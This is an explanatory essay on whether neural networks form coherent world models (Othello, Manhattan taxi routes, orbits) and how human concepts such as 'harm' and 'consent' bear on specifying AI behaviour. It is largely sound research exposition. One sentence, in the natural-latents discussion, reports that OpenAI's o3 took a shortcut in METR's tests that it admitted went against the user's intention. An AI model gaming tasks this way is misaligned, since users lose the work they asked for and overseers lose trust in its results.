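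Linear probes did poorly in that first study because the researchers had trained them to classify each square as black, white or empty. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg instead trained a linear probe to classify whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. This worked, and changing the activations along the probe's directions changed which moves the network predicted. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu found that a linear probe worked even on a single-layer network. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier work suggests that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

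Language models trained on ordinary text also contain geographical information. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fitted linear probes to the activations that Llama 2 models produce for the names of places, and separately for the names of historical figures and works of art. The probes could predict latitude and longitude for the places, and dates for the people and works. These results don't show how consistent the information is. A probe could recover the right coordinates for Lyon and Marseille from a model that still gives impossible directions from one to the other.

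### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested coherence directly. They turned New York taxi journeys into sequences of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The underlying map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers from scratch on shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances, and random walks.

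The networks did very well on the usual tests. The next turn they ranked as most likely was legal almost every time, and a probe recovered the current intersection in more than 90 per cent of examples. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest path for 97 per cent of new pairs of starting points and destinations.

However, a network's ability to produce legal next moves is weak evidence that it contains a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

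They therefore compared longer continuations. In their compression test, they took two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, and checked whether the network allowed the same continuations after both. The shortest-path network scored only 0.10 out of 1, and the random-walk network scored 0.50. In their distinction test, they took routes that lead to different situations and checked whether the network accepted the continuations that are possible from only one of them. The shortest-path network identified 20 per cent of these continuations, and the random-walk network identified practically all of them.

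The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes between 6,400 pairs of points. It contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers that don't exist. Isolated errors could not explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

Detours made the shortest-path network much less reliable. The researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. When they replaced 1 per cent of turns, its share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent, and when they replaced 10 per cent, it fell to 6 per cent. A driver with a good map would lose some time after a wrong turn but would still know where she was. The random-walk network still produced valid routes about half the time when the researchers replaced three-quarters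 of its turns.

The result was similar in Othello. A network trained on championship games and one trained on synthetic games performed similarly on the older tests, but only the synthetic one usually treated different openings that led to the same board as equivalent. It also continued to play almost perfectly after forced moves, whereas the championship network failed immediately. In both domains, the network trained only on skilled play had the worse map, perhaps because skilled players rarely face the situations that follow a mistake.

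### A second look at the taxi network

A network with an accurate map could still produce faulty routes, just as a person with an accurate map can get lost by misjudging where she is on it. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's internals and found a much better map than its routes had suggested.

They looked for a *feature* for each intersection. A feature is a property that a network represents, often as a direction in the space of its activations. To find each one, they averaged the activations over many visits to the intersection and subtracted the average over all intersections. With these features they could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections at least nine times out of ten.

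To test whether the network used the features, they chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to get there. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's feature from the network's activations and added the other's. In 200 such cases, the network chose the correct move for the other intersection 93 per cent of the time. It did so 8 per cent of the time when they used the features of random intersections instead, and never when they left the activations unchanged.

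The network also represented streets. The researchers added an intersection's feature, gave the network a move and recorded which intersection's feature grew most. That intersection was the correct neighbour for 76.6 per cent of the streets tested. A separate signal encoded the direction of the destination. Without this signal, the network still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

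Beckmann and colleagues trace the bad routes to overlap in the network's stored map, which packs more than 4,500 intersection features into a small part of the activation space. When the signal for the taxi's true location is weak, overlapping signals from other intersections can favour moves that are legal at those intersections but not at the taxi's location. Many of these confusions do no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features. The signal for the true location is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and has at least 20 to go. This is the case for 0.1 per cent of moments in ordinary journeys and 5.4 per cent in the journeys used to redraw the map.

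To check their diagnosis, the researchers strengthened the feature for the correct intersection after every move. The share of journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports the diagnosis, although a score of 0.69 means that much of the failure remained.

Their better verdict applies to random-walk networks only. They ran the same measurements on the other two networks, with these results:

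| Routes used in training | Valid routes without detours (Vafa and colleagues) | Valid routes with 10% of turns replaced by the lowest-ranked legal turn | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time (Beckmann and colleagues) | Streets recovered by a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 6% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest paths, altered distances | 96% | 4% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

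The low figures for intersections are consistent with the earlier probe's accuracy of more than 90 per cent. That probe used a different method, and its score was an average over examples, whereas Beckmann and colleagues count the intersections that can be identified reliably. The original conclusion still looks right for the two networks trained on efficient routes. They had learned which direction to head in but had only a poor map of the streets.

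Beckmann and colleagues cite 2026 work by Lepori and others, who found that language models sometimes form a representation from the text in their context but do not use it when a task requires it.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

A street map records which places connect. A world model of the solar system would have to include the forces that move the planets. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Newton explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to other problems:

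*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that can predict orbits has also learned Newton's law of gravity. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small set of examples) to predict the force on a planet. If the network had organised its knowledge around Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough.

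Vafa and colleagues gave the network 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger version of the test, they ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), doesn't include distance. A simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a patchwork of rules for particular tasks.

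They also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet in each of five solar systems, with 10 of 450 force values filled in, and asked for the rest. Most of the results were poor. The prompt didn't tell the models that the values were forces, and all three models date from the first half of 2025, so this small test is weak evidence about current models.

In the same study, the researchers returned to Othello. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a transformer on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different move orders that led to the same board. The transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 whether or not it had already been trained on Othello games. The trained transformer was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in a taxi network that also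 had a detailed, working map, so such grouping doesn't show that a map is missing. Training on games also raised the transformer's accuracy from 75 to 96 per cent on the new task of judging which colour had more discs, so it had evidently learned something about the board that it could use in other tasks.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed because its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the network had no information about which bins were close together, and it never fully learned this. Its distances were therefore unreliable, so it could hardly work out a force that depends on distance.

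Liu and colleagues gave their networks continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They varied how many past positions a network could see and measured how well linear probes recovered each quantity using R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a probe no better than guessing the average. When the network saw 100 positions, R² was about 0.998 for the dimensions of the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force. When it saw only two, R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because the current and previous positions determine the next one over a short interval.

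So a small design choice can decide which kind of model a network learns. But Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they have not shown that the network uses the force in its calculations. They also gave every sun the same mass, so the force per unit of a planet's mass depended only on the planet's position. The networks given 100 positions made the better long-range predictions. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network organised around forces would cope better with situations unlike its training data.

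### Grid cells in artificial networks

In 2018 Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained an artificial network to keep track of its position from its own movements, a task called path integration, and reported units that fired in a hexagonal pattern like the brain's grid cells. This suggested that brains may have grid cells because any system that learns path integration ends up with them.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete disputed this in 2022. They trained many such networks with different settings and found that the networks often learned to track position without forming grids. Such networks are usually trained to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, and the modeller chooses the shape of that activity. Grids appeared mainly for particular choices of shape. Sorscher and colleagues defended the earlier work, arguing that a mathematical theory of these networks explains why grids appear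 under some settings and not others.

If Sorscher and colleagues are right, the choice of settings is less arbitrary than its critics suggest, but the grids still depend on more than tracking position. A network without hexagonal units may therefore have a good map. Hexagonal units are also poor evidence that different networks, or networks and brains, will independently arrive at the same code.

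### Who reads the map?

Guest and Martin, in *Are Neurocognitive Representations ‘Small Cakes’?*, object to scientists' use of the idea of a cognitive map. Their title comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who remarked that a recipe for cake cannot include a cake, however small, among its ingredients. They argue that an ordinary map helps only someone who can already read it, so explaining navigation by a map in the head leaves the map reader's intelligence unexplained. If the reader is another system with its own map, that system's ability to read its map needs explaining too.

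They make a related complaint about place cells and concept cells (neurons that respond to one person or thing in many different forms). An experimenter knows where the rat is, finds a neuron whose activity matches that location, and calls it a place cell. They think the match itself needs explaining, and that much of its supposed meaning comes from the experimenter. They extend the warning to AI, citing Schaeffer and colleagues when discussing scientists who build their own understanding into a model. The grid-cell networks fit that description well, since the modellers supplied the place cells that the networks learned to imitate.

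The objection is weaker where researchers have intervened on a network's features. In the taxi network, the feature for an intersection raises the scores of moves that are legal there and lowers the scores of other moves. Later layers use the feature through ordinary arithmetic, so no inner navigator is needed to read the map. The researchers' labels also implied a prediction that could have failed, namely that swapping two features would make the network move as if it were somewhere else.

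Interventions still depend partly on the researcher. People decided to look for intersections in the taxi network, just as people first looked for black and white discs in the Othello network and then found a description that suited it better. Guest and Martin's caution also still applies to the taxi network. A linear formula can recover the latitude and longitude of intersections from the network's features with an R² of 0.988, and a plot of this layout looks like a map of Manhattan to a person. But Beckmann and colleagues say they have not shown that the network uses the layout, so it may not function as a map there.

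### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

If a network has a coherent map and uses it reliably, an overseer who knows the map and the destination can work out what the network will probably do when a road closes. If the map is incoherent, good results on familiar routes support predictions only about familiar routes. Without detours, the shortest-path and random-walk networks both produced valid routes 99 per cent of the time, so an overseer could not have learned from an ordinary test which of them would fail when detours were added.

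Reading the map may not give enough warning either. Beckmann and colleagues attribute 24 per cent of the illegal moves in the redrawn journeys to weaker signals from other intersections, which affected the choice even though the correct intersection was still the most active feature. An overseer watching the strongest feature would have seen the right location just before the wrong move. The failures were also disproportionately common late in long journeys, which short tests would not cover.

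Developers could test for these problems without examining the network's internals. They could force an agent into mistakes and see whether it recovers, or bring it to the same situation in two ways and compare what it does next. For example, a programming agent might reach the same files and permissions after doing its work in two orders. But Vafa and colleagues could score their networks exactly only because they had a complete list of situations and legal moves. Such a list exists for board games and the streets of Manhattan, but not for most of the work people want AI agents to do.

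## Human concepts and what a specification means

Suppose an AI agent manages a hospital's appointments, and the hospital has told it not to harm people. A surgeon falls ill, and the agent has to postpone some operations. Whether it can obey depends on whether a month's delay or a frightening letter counts as harm, and whether a pregnant patient's unborn child is one of the "people". Mineault and colleagues describe the aim of specification as getting AI systems to "do what we mean, not what we say". Here, what the hospital means depends mostly on the concepts behind the words "harm" and "people".

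A *concept* is a mental category that groups things and guides inference about new cases. Someone who learns that an unfamiliar liquid is a poison can infer that she shouldn't drink it and should keep it away from children. Concepts differ from words, since "dog" and the French "chien" express the same concept, while "bank" can express two. They also differ from training labels, which record only what an annotator decided about each example, and from features inside a network. A feature may match the labels on every training example and then group new cases in a way no person would. Developers supply words and labels, but they need the resulting features to behave like the concept.

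### What a human concept consists of

The oldest theory is that a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. This works well for arithmetic. But in 1983 Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman found that people regarded being an odd number as all or nothing, yet rated 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, which a definition doesn't explain. Many everyday concepts have no agreed definition. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was "game", since it is hard to find a definition that includes chess, patience and throwing a ball against a wall but excludes everything that isn't a game.

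In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch showed that people consider robins better examples of birds than penguins, and that they confirm more quickly that typical members belong to a category than that atypical ones do. This suggested that people store a *prototype*, a summary of what members are typically like, and judge new cases by their similarity to it. But prototypes do not combine well. For example, a goldfish is an excellent example of a pet fish, but it is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish.

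Exemplar theories assume that people compare a new case with individual cases they remember, rather than with a summary of the category. Medin and Schaffer taught people artificial categories in 1978. Participants learned one item more easily than another that was closer to the category's average, apparently because the easier item closely resembled two other members. But people can also reason about categories whose members they have never met. For example, we can infer that people born in 2100 will need food.

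Other psychologists argue that people group things using a theory of why they belong together. In 1989 Lance Rips asked people about a round object between a quarter (an American coin) and a pizza in size. They judged it more similar to the quarter but more likely to be a pizza, because they knew that the mint fixes the size of coins. One problem for this account is that people often know very little about the things they can identify. Most of us can recognise a zip but can't explain how it works, and two people with incompatible theories of disease can still both be talking about influenza.

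Peter Gärdenfors's theory of *conceptual spaces* represents things as points along dimensions such as hue, brightness and saturation. He proposed that natural concepts occupy *convex* regions, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. If two shades are red, so is every shade on the line between them. Gerhard Jäger found in 2010 that colour categories in a survey of 110 languages were approximately convex. The theory also explains how a few examples can determine a whole category. If each point belongs to the nearest prototype, measured by straight-line distance, the resulting regions are always convex.

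The theory is harder to apply when nobody knows the right dimensions. A surgeon's incision can be physically identical whether or not the patient agreed to it, so a space for "harm" would need a dimension for consent, which is itself disputed. *Navigating Conceptual Space* (Leikanger, 2022) proposes treating reasoning as movement through a conceptual space, much as the brain may use map-like codes for things other than places. In its experiments, however, the agent chased coloured dots around a simulated plane and was given the coordinates.

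Each of these theories may be right about some concepts, which matters when writing a specification. A definition of harm would miss cases its author did not foresee. A system that judged harm by its similarity to typical cases would recognise a punch more readily than a slow leak of solvent into drinking water. A system that used a theory of how solvents affect the body would identify the leak as harmful at once.

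### Concept cells

In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings of concept cells in people with epilepsy. Doctors had placed electrodes in the patients' medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus, to locate the source of their seizures. One neuron fired for varied photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for other pictures. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. The response to the name is the most striking, because the name looks nothing like her face.

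These findings don't show that each concept has its own neuron. The researchers could show each patient only a few pictures, and some of the researchers later estimated that such a cell probably responds to between 50 and 150 different things. The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, so it may have encoded an association as well as an identity. People with severe damage to the hippocampus usually still know what a dog is, which suggests that these cells help link concepts to memories rather than store what those concepts mean. The best-known examples also concern particular people and places, so we can learn little from them about where the brain draws the line between harm and discomfort.

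### Learning a concept from four numbers

People can often grasp a concept from very few examples. Joshua Tenenbaum studied this with a game in which a computer program accepts some whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the player has to work out which. If the only example is 16, many rules fit. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, most people are confident that the rule is powers of two.

Tenenbaum explained this with Bayes' rule, which combines how plausible a hypothesis was beforehand with how well it predicts the evidence. For a hypothesis *h* that contains all *n* examples, if the program picks each example at random from the numbers it accepts,

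*P*(*h* | examples) ∝ *P*(*h*) × (1 / |*h*|)ⁿ,

where *P*(*h*) is the hypothesis's prior probability and |*h*| is the number of members it has. Small hypotheses gain with every example, because each of their members was more likely to come up.

| Hypothesis | Members | Probability of 16 alone | Probability of all four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers up to 100 | 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 |
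| Powers of two from 2 to 64 | 6 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 1,296 |
| The same powers of two, except 32 | 5 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 625 |

After one example, the evidence favours powers of two over even numbers by a factor of 50/6, or about 8. After four, the factor is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800. A player who initially thought even numbers ten times as likely would still slightly prefer them after seeing 16, but after all four examples she would prefer powers of two by about 480 to 1. If the rule were "even numbers", four examples would be very unlikely to all be powers of two.

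The last row of the table shows how much depends on the prior. "Powers of two except 32" fits the examples about twice as well as "powers of two", yet hardly anyone considers it because it seems an odd rule for anyone to have in mind. A machine with the same formula but different priors could reach a different conclusion from the same examples, and more computing power wouldn't correct that conclusion.

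The narrowing also depends on how someone chose the examples. If a player names numbers at random and the program only answers yes or no, small hypotheses gain no advantage from their size. Fei Xu and Tenenbaum found a similar effect in word learning. Children and adults tended to apply a new word only to Dalmatians after hearing it used for three of them, but were more willing to include other dogs after hearing it used for one. Learners generalised more broadly when they picked the further examples themselves than when a teacher picked them. People treat a helpful teacher's choice of examples as a clue to what the teacher means.

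For an AI, a narrow reading of examples is safer when they illustrate a permission than when they illustrate a prohibition. If a user shows an agent three temporary files that it may delete, the agent should infer that it may delete temporary files, not everything on the disk. But an agent that saw stabbing, poisoning and burning as examples of prohibited harm could infer that "harm" means bodily injury, and conclude that emptying someone's bank account is allowed. A developer who wants a broad prohibition has to include varied examples, or give the system a prior that reflects why people prohibit such things.

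### Naming the concepts in advance

In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced *concept bottleneck models* as a way to make networks base their decisions on human concepts. In one test, a network estimated signs that doctors look for in knee X-rays, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then predicted the severity of arthritis from those estimates alone. The models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and a doctor could correct a wrong estimate and see how the prediction changed.

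However, the named concepts can carry more information than their names suggest. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this in 2021 with handwritten digits. Their bottleneck had two concepts, "this is a 4" and "this is a 5", and the network had to say whether each digit was odd or even. On test images that contained no 4s or 5s, both concepts were always false, so they should not have helped the network tell odd from even. The network still did better than chance. Its concept scores were decimals, and a small difference between two scores near zero could encode something about the rest of the digit. Rounding every score to yes or no removes this extra information, but accuracy can suffer if the named concepts do not cover everything the task requires.

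In the hospital, a bottleneck might contain a score for "the patient consented". If that score also carried information about the patient's age or income, an auditor would see consent as an acceptable reason for a decision that partly depended on age or income. Correcting the score might then have unexpected effects.

A *probabilistic program* states a concept more explicitly. It generates examples of the concept step by step, with random choices, and a computer can work backwards from an example to the steps that probably produced it. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum represented handwritten characters as programs that combine pen strokes. Given one example of an unfamiliar character, their system had to find another example of it among 20 candidates. It was wrong 3.3 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent for people. The system had already learned about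 strokes from other alphabets, which gave it a useful prior.

Mineault and colleagues propose scaling up such models of human thought with better probabilistic programming and foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks. A program for consent could have separate variables for whether a person understood the proposal, was free to refuse, and agreed. Readers could inspect and debate each variable. But something still has to judge from a conversation or a video whether the person was free to refuse. If a neural network does that, much of the original problem remains in that variable.

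Writing the concept down also exposes disagreements that a word can hide. In 2022 Richens, Beard and Thompson proposed a formal definition of harm that compares what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action. A known problem with simple comparisons of this kind is that if two people each put a fatal dose in someone's drink, neither leaves him worse off than he would otherwise have been. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern published another definition the same year, using a theory of causation designed for cases with more than one sufficient cause.

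### The natural abstraction hypothesis

This would be less pressing if AI systems learned human concepts on their own, as John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, thinks they may. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), he suggests that most high-level human concepts summarise the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review by Chan, Lang and Jenner, illustrates the idea with a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but the position of each hair has no effect that the mouse could predict. Most other creatures would also do well to track the cat's position and ignore its hairs, whatever their goals.

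*Natural Abstractions* separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical account of what those abstractions are. The evidence it reviews on the first claim is mixed. Separately trained image networks often learn similar features, and animals from fruit flies to macaques have neurons tuned to edges at particular angles. But networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, have learned different representations for a mathematical task.

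Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one system's concepts must be translatable into another's. A *latent* is a hidden variable that a model uses to explain its observations. Imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two distant parts of a container of gas. Alice's latent is the temperature, which meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once Alice knows the temperature, the details of one part tell her nothing more about the other.
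- *Redundancy*: she can work out the temperature from either part alone.

Bob may use different latents, but they too must account for everything that the two parts have in common. The temperature can be worked out from either part, so Bob's latents must determine it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use the complete state of one part as his latent, so a concept that Alice could not recover from that part alone would have no guaranteed translation. The results hold approximately when the conditions are only approximately met.

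This is a strong result about temperature-like concepts, and it gives researchers conditions they can check where they had only a vague hope. "Harm" probably doesn't satisfy those conditions. Redundancy would require the victim's account and the medical record, for example, to each settle whether harm occurred, and they often disagree. The result also requires Alice and Bob to agree already on their predictions and on how to divide up what they observe. Finally, a translation lets an overseer find the concept but does not make the system act on it. In METR's tests, for example, OpenAI's model o3 took a shortcut and, when asked, said that the shortcut went against the user's intention.

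In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader argues that "trees" is more likely to be a natural concept than "justice", because justice depends on human social instincts and their long evolutionary history. Wentworth replies that different minds need not use all the same concepts. His main point is that natural concepts are well separated, so two people with an intuitive notion of snow will not have slightly different notions of it. That separation would help explain why we can learn a word's meaning from a few examples. Another reader gives a counterexample from American law, which once gave landowners unlimited control of the air above their land. The law changed after the aeroplane was invented, because the old boundary of ownership interfered with something people wanted to do.

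*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, accepts that systems often converge on similar abstractions, but compares this to sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar shapes under similar pressures. Such similarity may not last when the pressures change. Image classifiers and people agree about ordinary photographs of apples, but not about adversarial examples. The essay describes work by Fort and others in which classifiers had to give consistent answers when they saw an image at several resolutions. Attacks on these classifiers changed images in ways that made sense to people. To turn a cloud into a mountain, the attack added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. The classifiers' human-like concept of a mountain thus depended on a design choice as well as on the photographs. The essay warns that an AI system's concept of "good" could also match ours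 in ordinary cases but diverge from it when a powerful system optimises for it.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A related claim has had much more testing. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that as networks grow and train on more data and tasks, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from pictures or text. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. They argue that networks converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

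Huh and colleagues measured *representational similarity*, the degree to which two systems treat the same pairs of items as alike or different. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, then did the same for its caption with a language model, and counted how many items appeared in both lists. The lists overlapped more when the language model was better. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether that is strong agreement or weak. They also concede that some information can be conveyed in only one medium. It is hard to imagine a picture that conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech" or much of what we mean by consent.

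Four studies from 2026 re-examined how much the networks share. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some similarity scores rise with a network's size even when there is no real similarity. Wider layers produce more chance similarity, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to search for the best match. To correct for this, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data usually produced. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

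Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question even the agreement on neighbours. With only 1,024 items to choose from, two models may pick the same neighbour because no closer match is available. When the researchers searched among 15 million items, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance but a long way from a shared representation. With more choice, a vision model might match a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. Pairs of models trained on the same medium did not show this decline. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also found that scores rise with better language models but level off among recent ones.

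*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) gives the hypothesis more support. It reports that relations between items converge in their overall structure as well as in local neighbourhoods, though the convergence weakens under measures that require closer agreement on distances. This conflicts with Gröger and colleagues' view that the convergence is local, but all three studies find that agreement weakens or disappears under stricter tests of detail.

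For specification, agreement on how to reason about a case matters as much as agreement on what the case resembles. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. The models were most similar while processing the input, before they reached a decision, and on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612. Gröger and colleagues found that size inflates the measure used in that comparison, so the exact gap may be unreliable. The result is still a reason not to treat every high similarity score as evidence that the models have learned something about the world.

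Philosophers object to the hypothesis on other grounds. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a correlation does not settle what a representation is about. In the standard example, known as the disjunction problem, a state in a frog's brain occurs whenever the frog sees a fly or a small black pellet, and the correlation leaves open whether the state represents only flies or both flies and pellets. Similarly, a feature that responds to descriptions of harm might represent harm, or it might represent "things that annotators reject". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations from different media align, but argues that they can't converge on the supposed endpoint, a probability distribution over events, because it isn't a representation.

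*An Ontology of Representations* argues that AI systems are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories present it, rather than on reality's own categories. If so, that would count against the Platonic hypothesis but be fairly helpful for specification, since a developer who writes "harm" means the human category. But the evidence on image and text models supports only broad agreement, and a rule against harm needs a precise boundary. A network that groups assaults with poisonings may still put a risky surgery on the wrong side of that boundary.

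### When people disagree about the boundary

Even a network that learned human concepts perfectly would face cases where people disagree. In most legal and philosophical accounts, deception undermines consent. But in 2020 Roseanna Sommers reported that in many of her scenarios, most of the ordinary people she surveyed said that someone who agreed because of a lie had still consented. A system trained on public judgements and one trained on legal texts could therefore both learn a human concept of consent and give opposite answers about whether a deceived patient had consented.

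Developers can fine-tune a model on human judgements of similarity, or look inside it, perhaps with a sparse autoencoder, for a feature that responds to consent. Either way, they have to decide whose judgements count as correct. The law may settle this for the hospital's agent, but no single authority settles it for a companion chatbot used in many countries.

Averaging the answers would hide the disagreement. If half of the annotators call an act harmful and half do not, the act gets a label of 0.5, the same as if they had all found it slightly harmful. A system could instead keep several hypotheses about what "harm" covers, as the player of the number game does, and check whether they agree about the action it is considering. The hospital's agent could move a routine check-up by a day without asking anyone, because this isn't harmful under any plausible meaning of the word, but it should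 ask a doctor before postponing a cancer operation by a month.

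## Training AI on human judgements and brain recordings

A training label records a person's answer but little about how she reached it. When an annotator labels a photograph "dog", the label doesn't show which parts of the picture she relied on, whether she hesitated, or that she considers the dog more like a wolf than a lorry. A network can learn to produce the same labels from cues she didn't use, and then mislabel pictures unlike those in training. Researchers can collect some of the information that labels omit by asking people which pictures are alike, having them click on the parts that matter, or recording their brain activity while they look, listen or read.

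Mineault and colleagues describe training on human judgements and brain recordings as process supervision, which trains a system on how it reaches its answers as well as on whether they are right. They think recordings could help most when people's behaviour reveals little about their thinking. For example, a driver who brakes in time often can't explain how she knew to brake, and a person's answer to a moral question may not show what she considered.

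Labels can also divide the world in ways few people would. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and 90 of them are breeds of dog. A network trained on it has to tell these breeds apart, but the training does little to make it represent both dogs and fish as animals.

### Similarity as a training signal

Nobody knows which artificial unit should correspond to which neuron, so a developer can't copy a brain's representation directly into a network. Representational similarity avoids this problem by comparing relations between items. Researchers show both systems the same pictures and make a table for each system, recording how similarly it responds to the two pictures in each pair. They then compare the two tables.

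Suppose there are three pictures, with these similarities:

| Pair | In the brain, or in people's judgements | In the network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cat and lorry | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Dog and lorry | 0.2 | 0.2 |

One measure of the mismatch is the sum of the squared differences, which is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0 = 0.18. To turn this measurement into a training signal, the developer adds it to the ordinary loss:

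total loss = error on the labels + β × mismatch in similarity,

where β sets how much the mismatch counts. Training then moves the network's representation of the cat towards the dog and away from the lorry, while still rewarding correct labels. Studies differ in how they calculate the mismatch, and many use a correlation between the tables. A modest number of pictures provides many constraints, since 1,000 pictures form 499,500 pairs. Even a perfect match would show only that the two systems arrange these pictures alike, which they could do by different mechanisms.

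### The odd-one-out task

A common way to collect similarity judgements is to show people three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. Choosing one picture amounts to saying that the other two form the closest pair. If a model assigns a similarity *S* to each pair, a standard formula called the softmax converts the three similarities into probabilities:

*P*(*i* and *j* are the closest pair) = exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) / [exp(*S*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*S*ᵢₖ) + exp(*S*ⱼₖ)].

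For pictures of a dog, a fish and a spade, the calculation might go as follows:

| Pair | Similarity | Exponential | Probability that this pair is closest | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and fish | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | Spade |
| Dog and spade | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | Fish |
| Fish and spade | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | Dog |

The simplest training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.41 if she picks the spade and 2.41 if she picks the dog, so picking the dog would change the model much more.

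People often disagree about such sets, so a better loss compares the model's probabilities with the whole distribution of people's answers. Suppose 60 per cent of people would pick the spade, 30 per cent the fish and 10 per cent the dog. One such loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives the model in the table a penalty of only about 0.01. A model that gave the spade a probability of 99 per cent and split the rest equally would get about 1.23, even though most people also pick the spade. The model therefore learns which cases people find difficult as well as what they usually answer.

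Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, applied this method to large vision models. They argue that such models represent fine distinctions well (one breed of dog from another) but broad ones poorly (animals from tools). Human judgements are too expensive to collect for millions of photographs, so the researchers built a model that imitates them:

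1. They took an existing model, trained on pictures with captions, and learned a linear transformation of its representations that best predicted people's choices in THINGS, a collection with 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 objects. This model became the teacher.
2. They used the teacher's representations to sort ImageNet photographs into clusters, and drew 10 million sets of three, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. The teacher supplied probabilities for every set.
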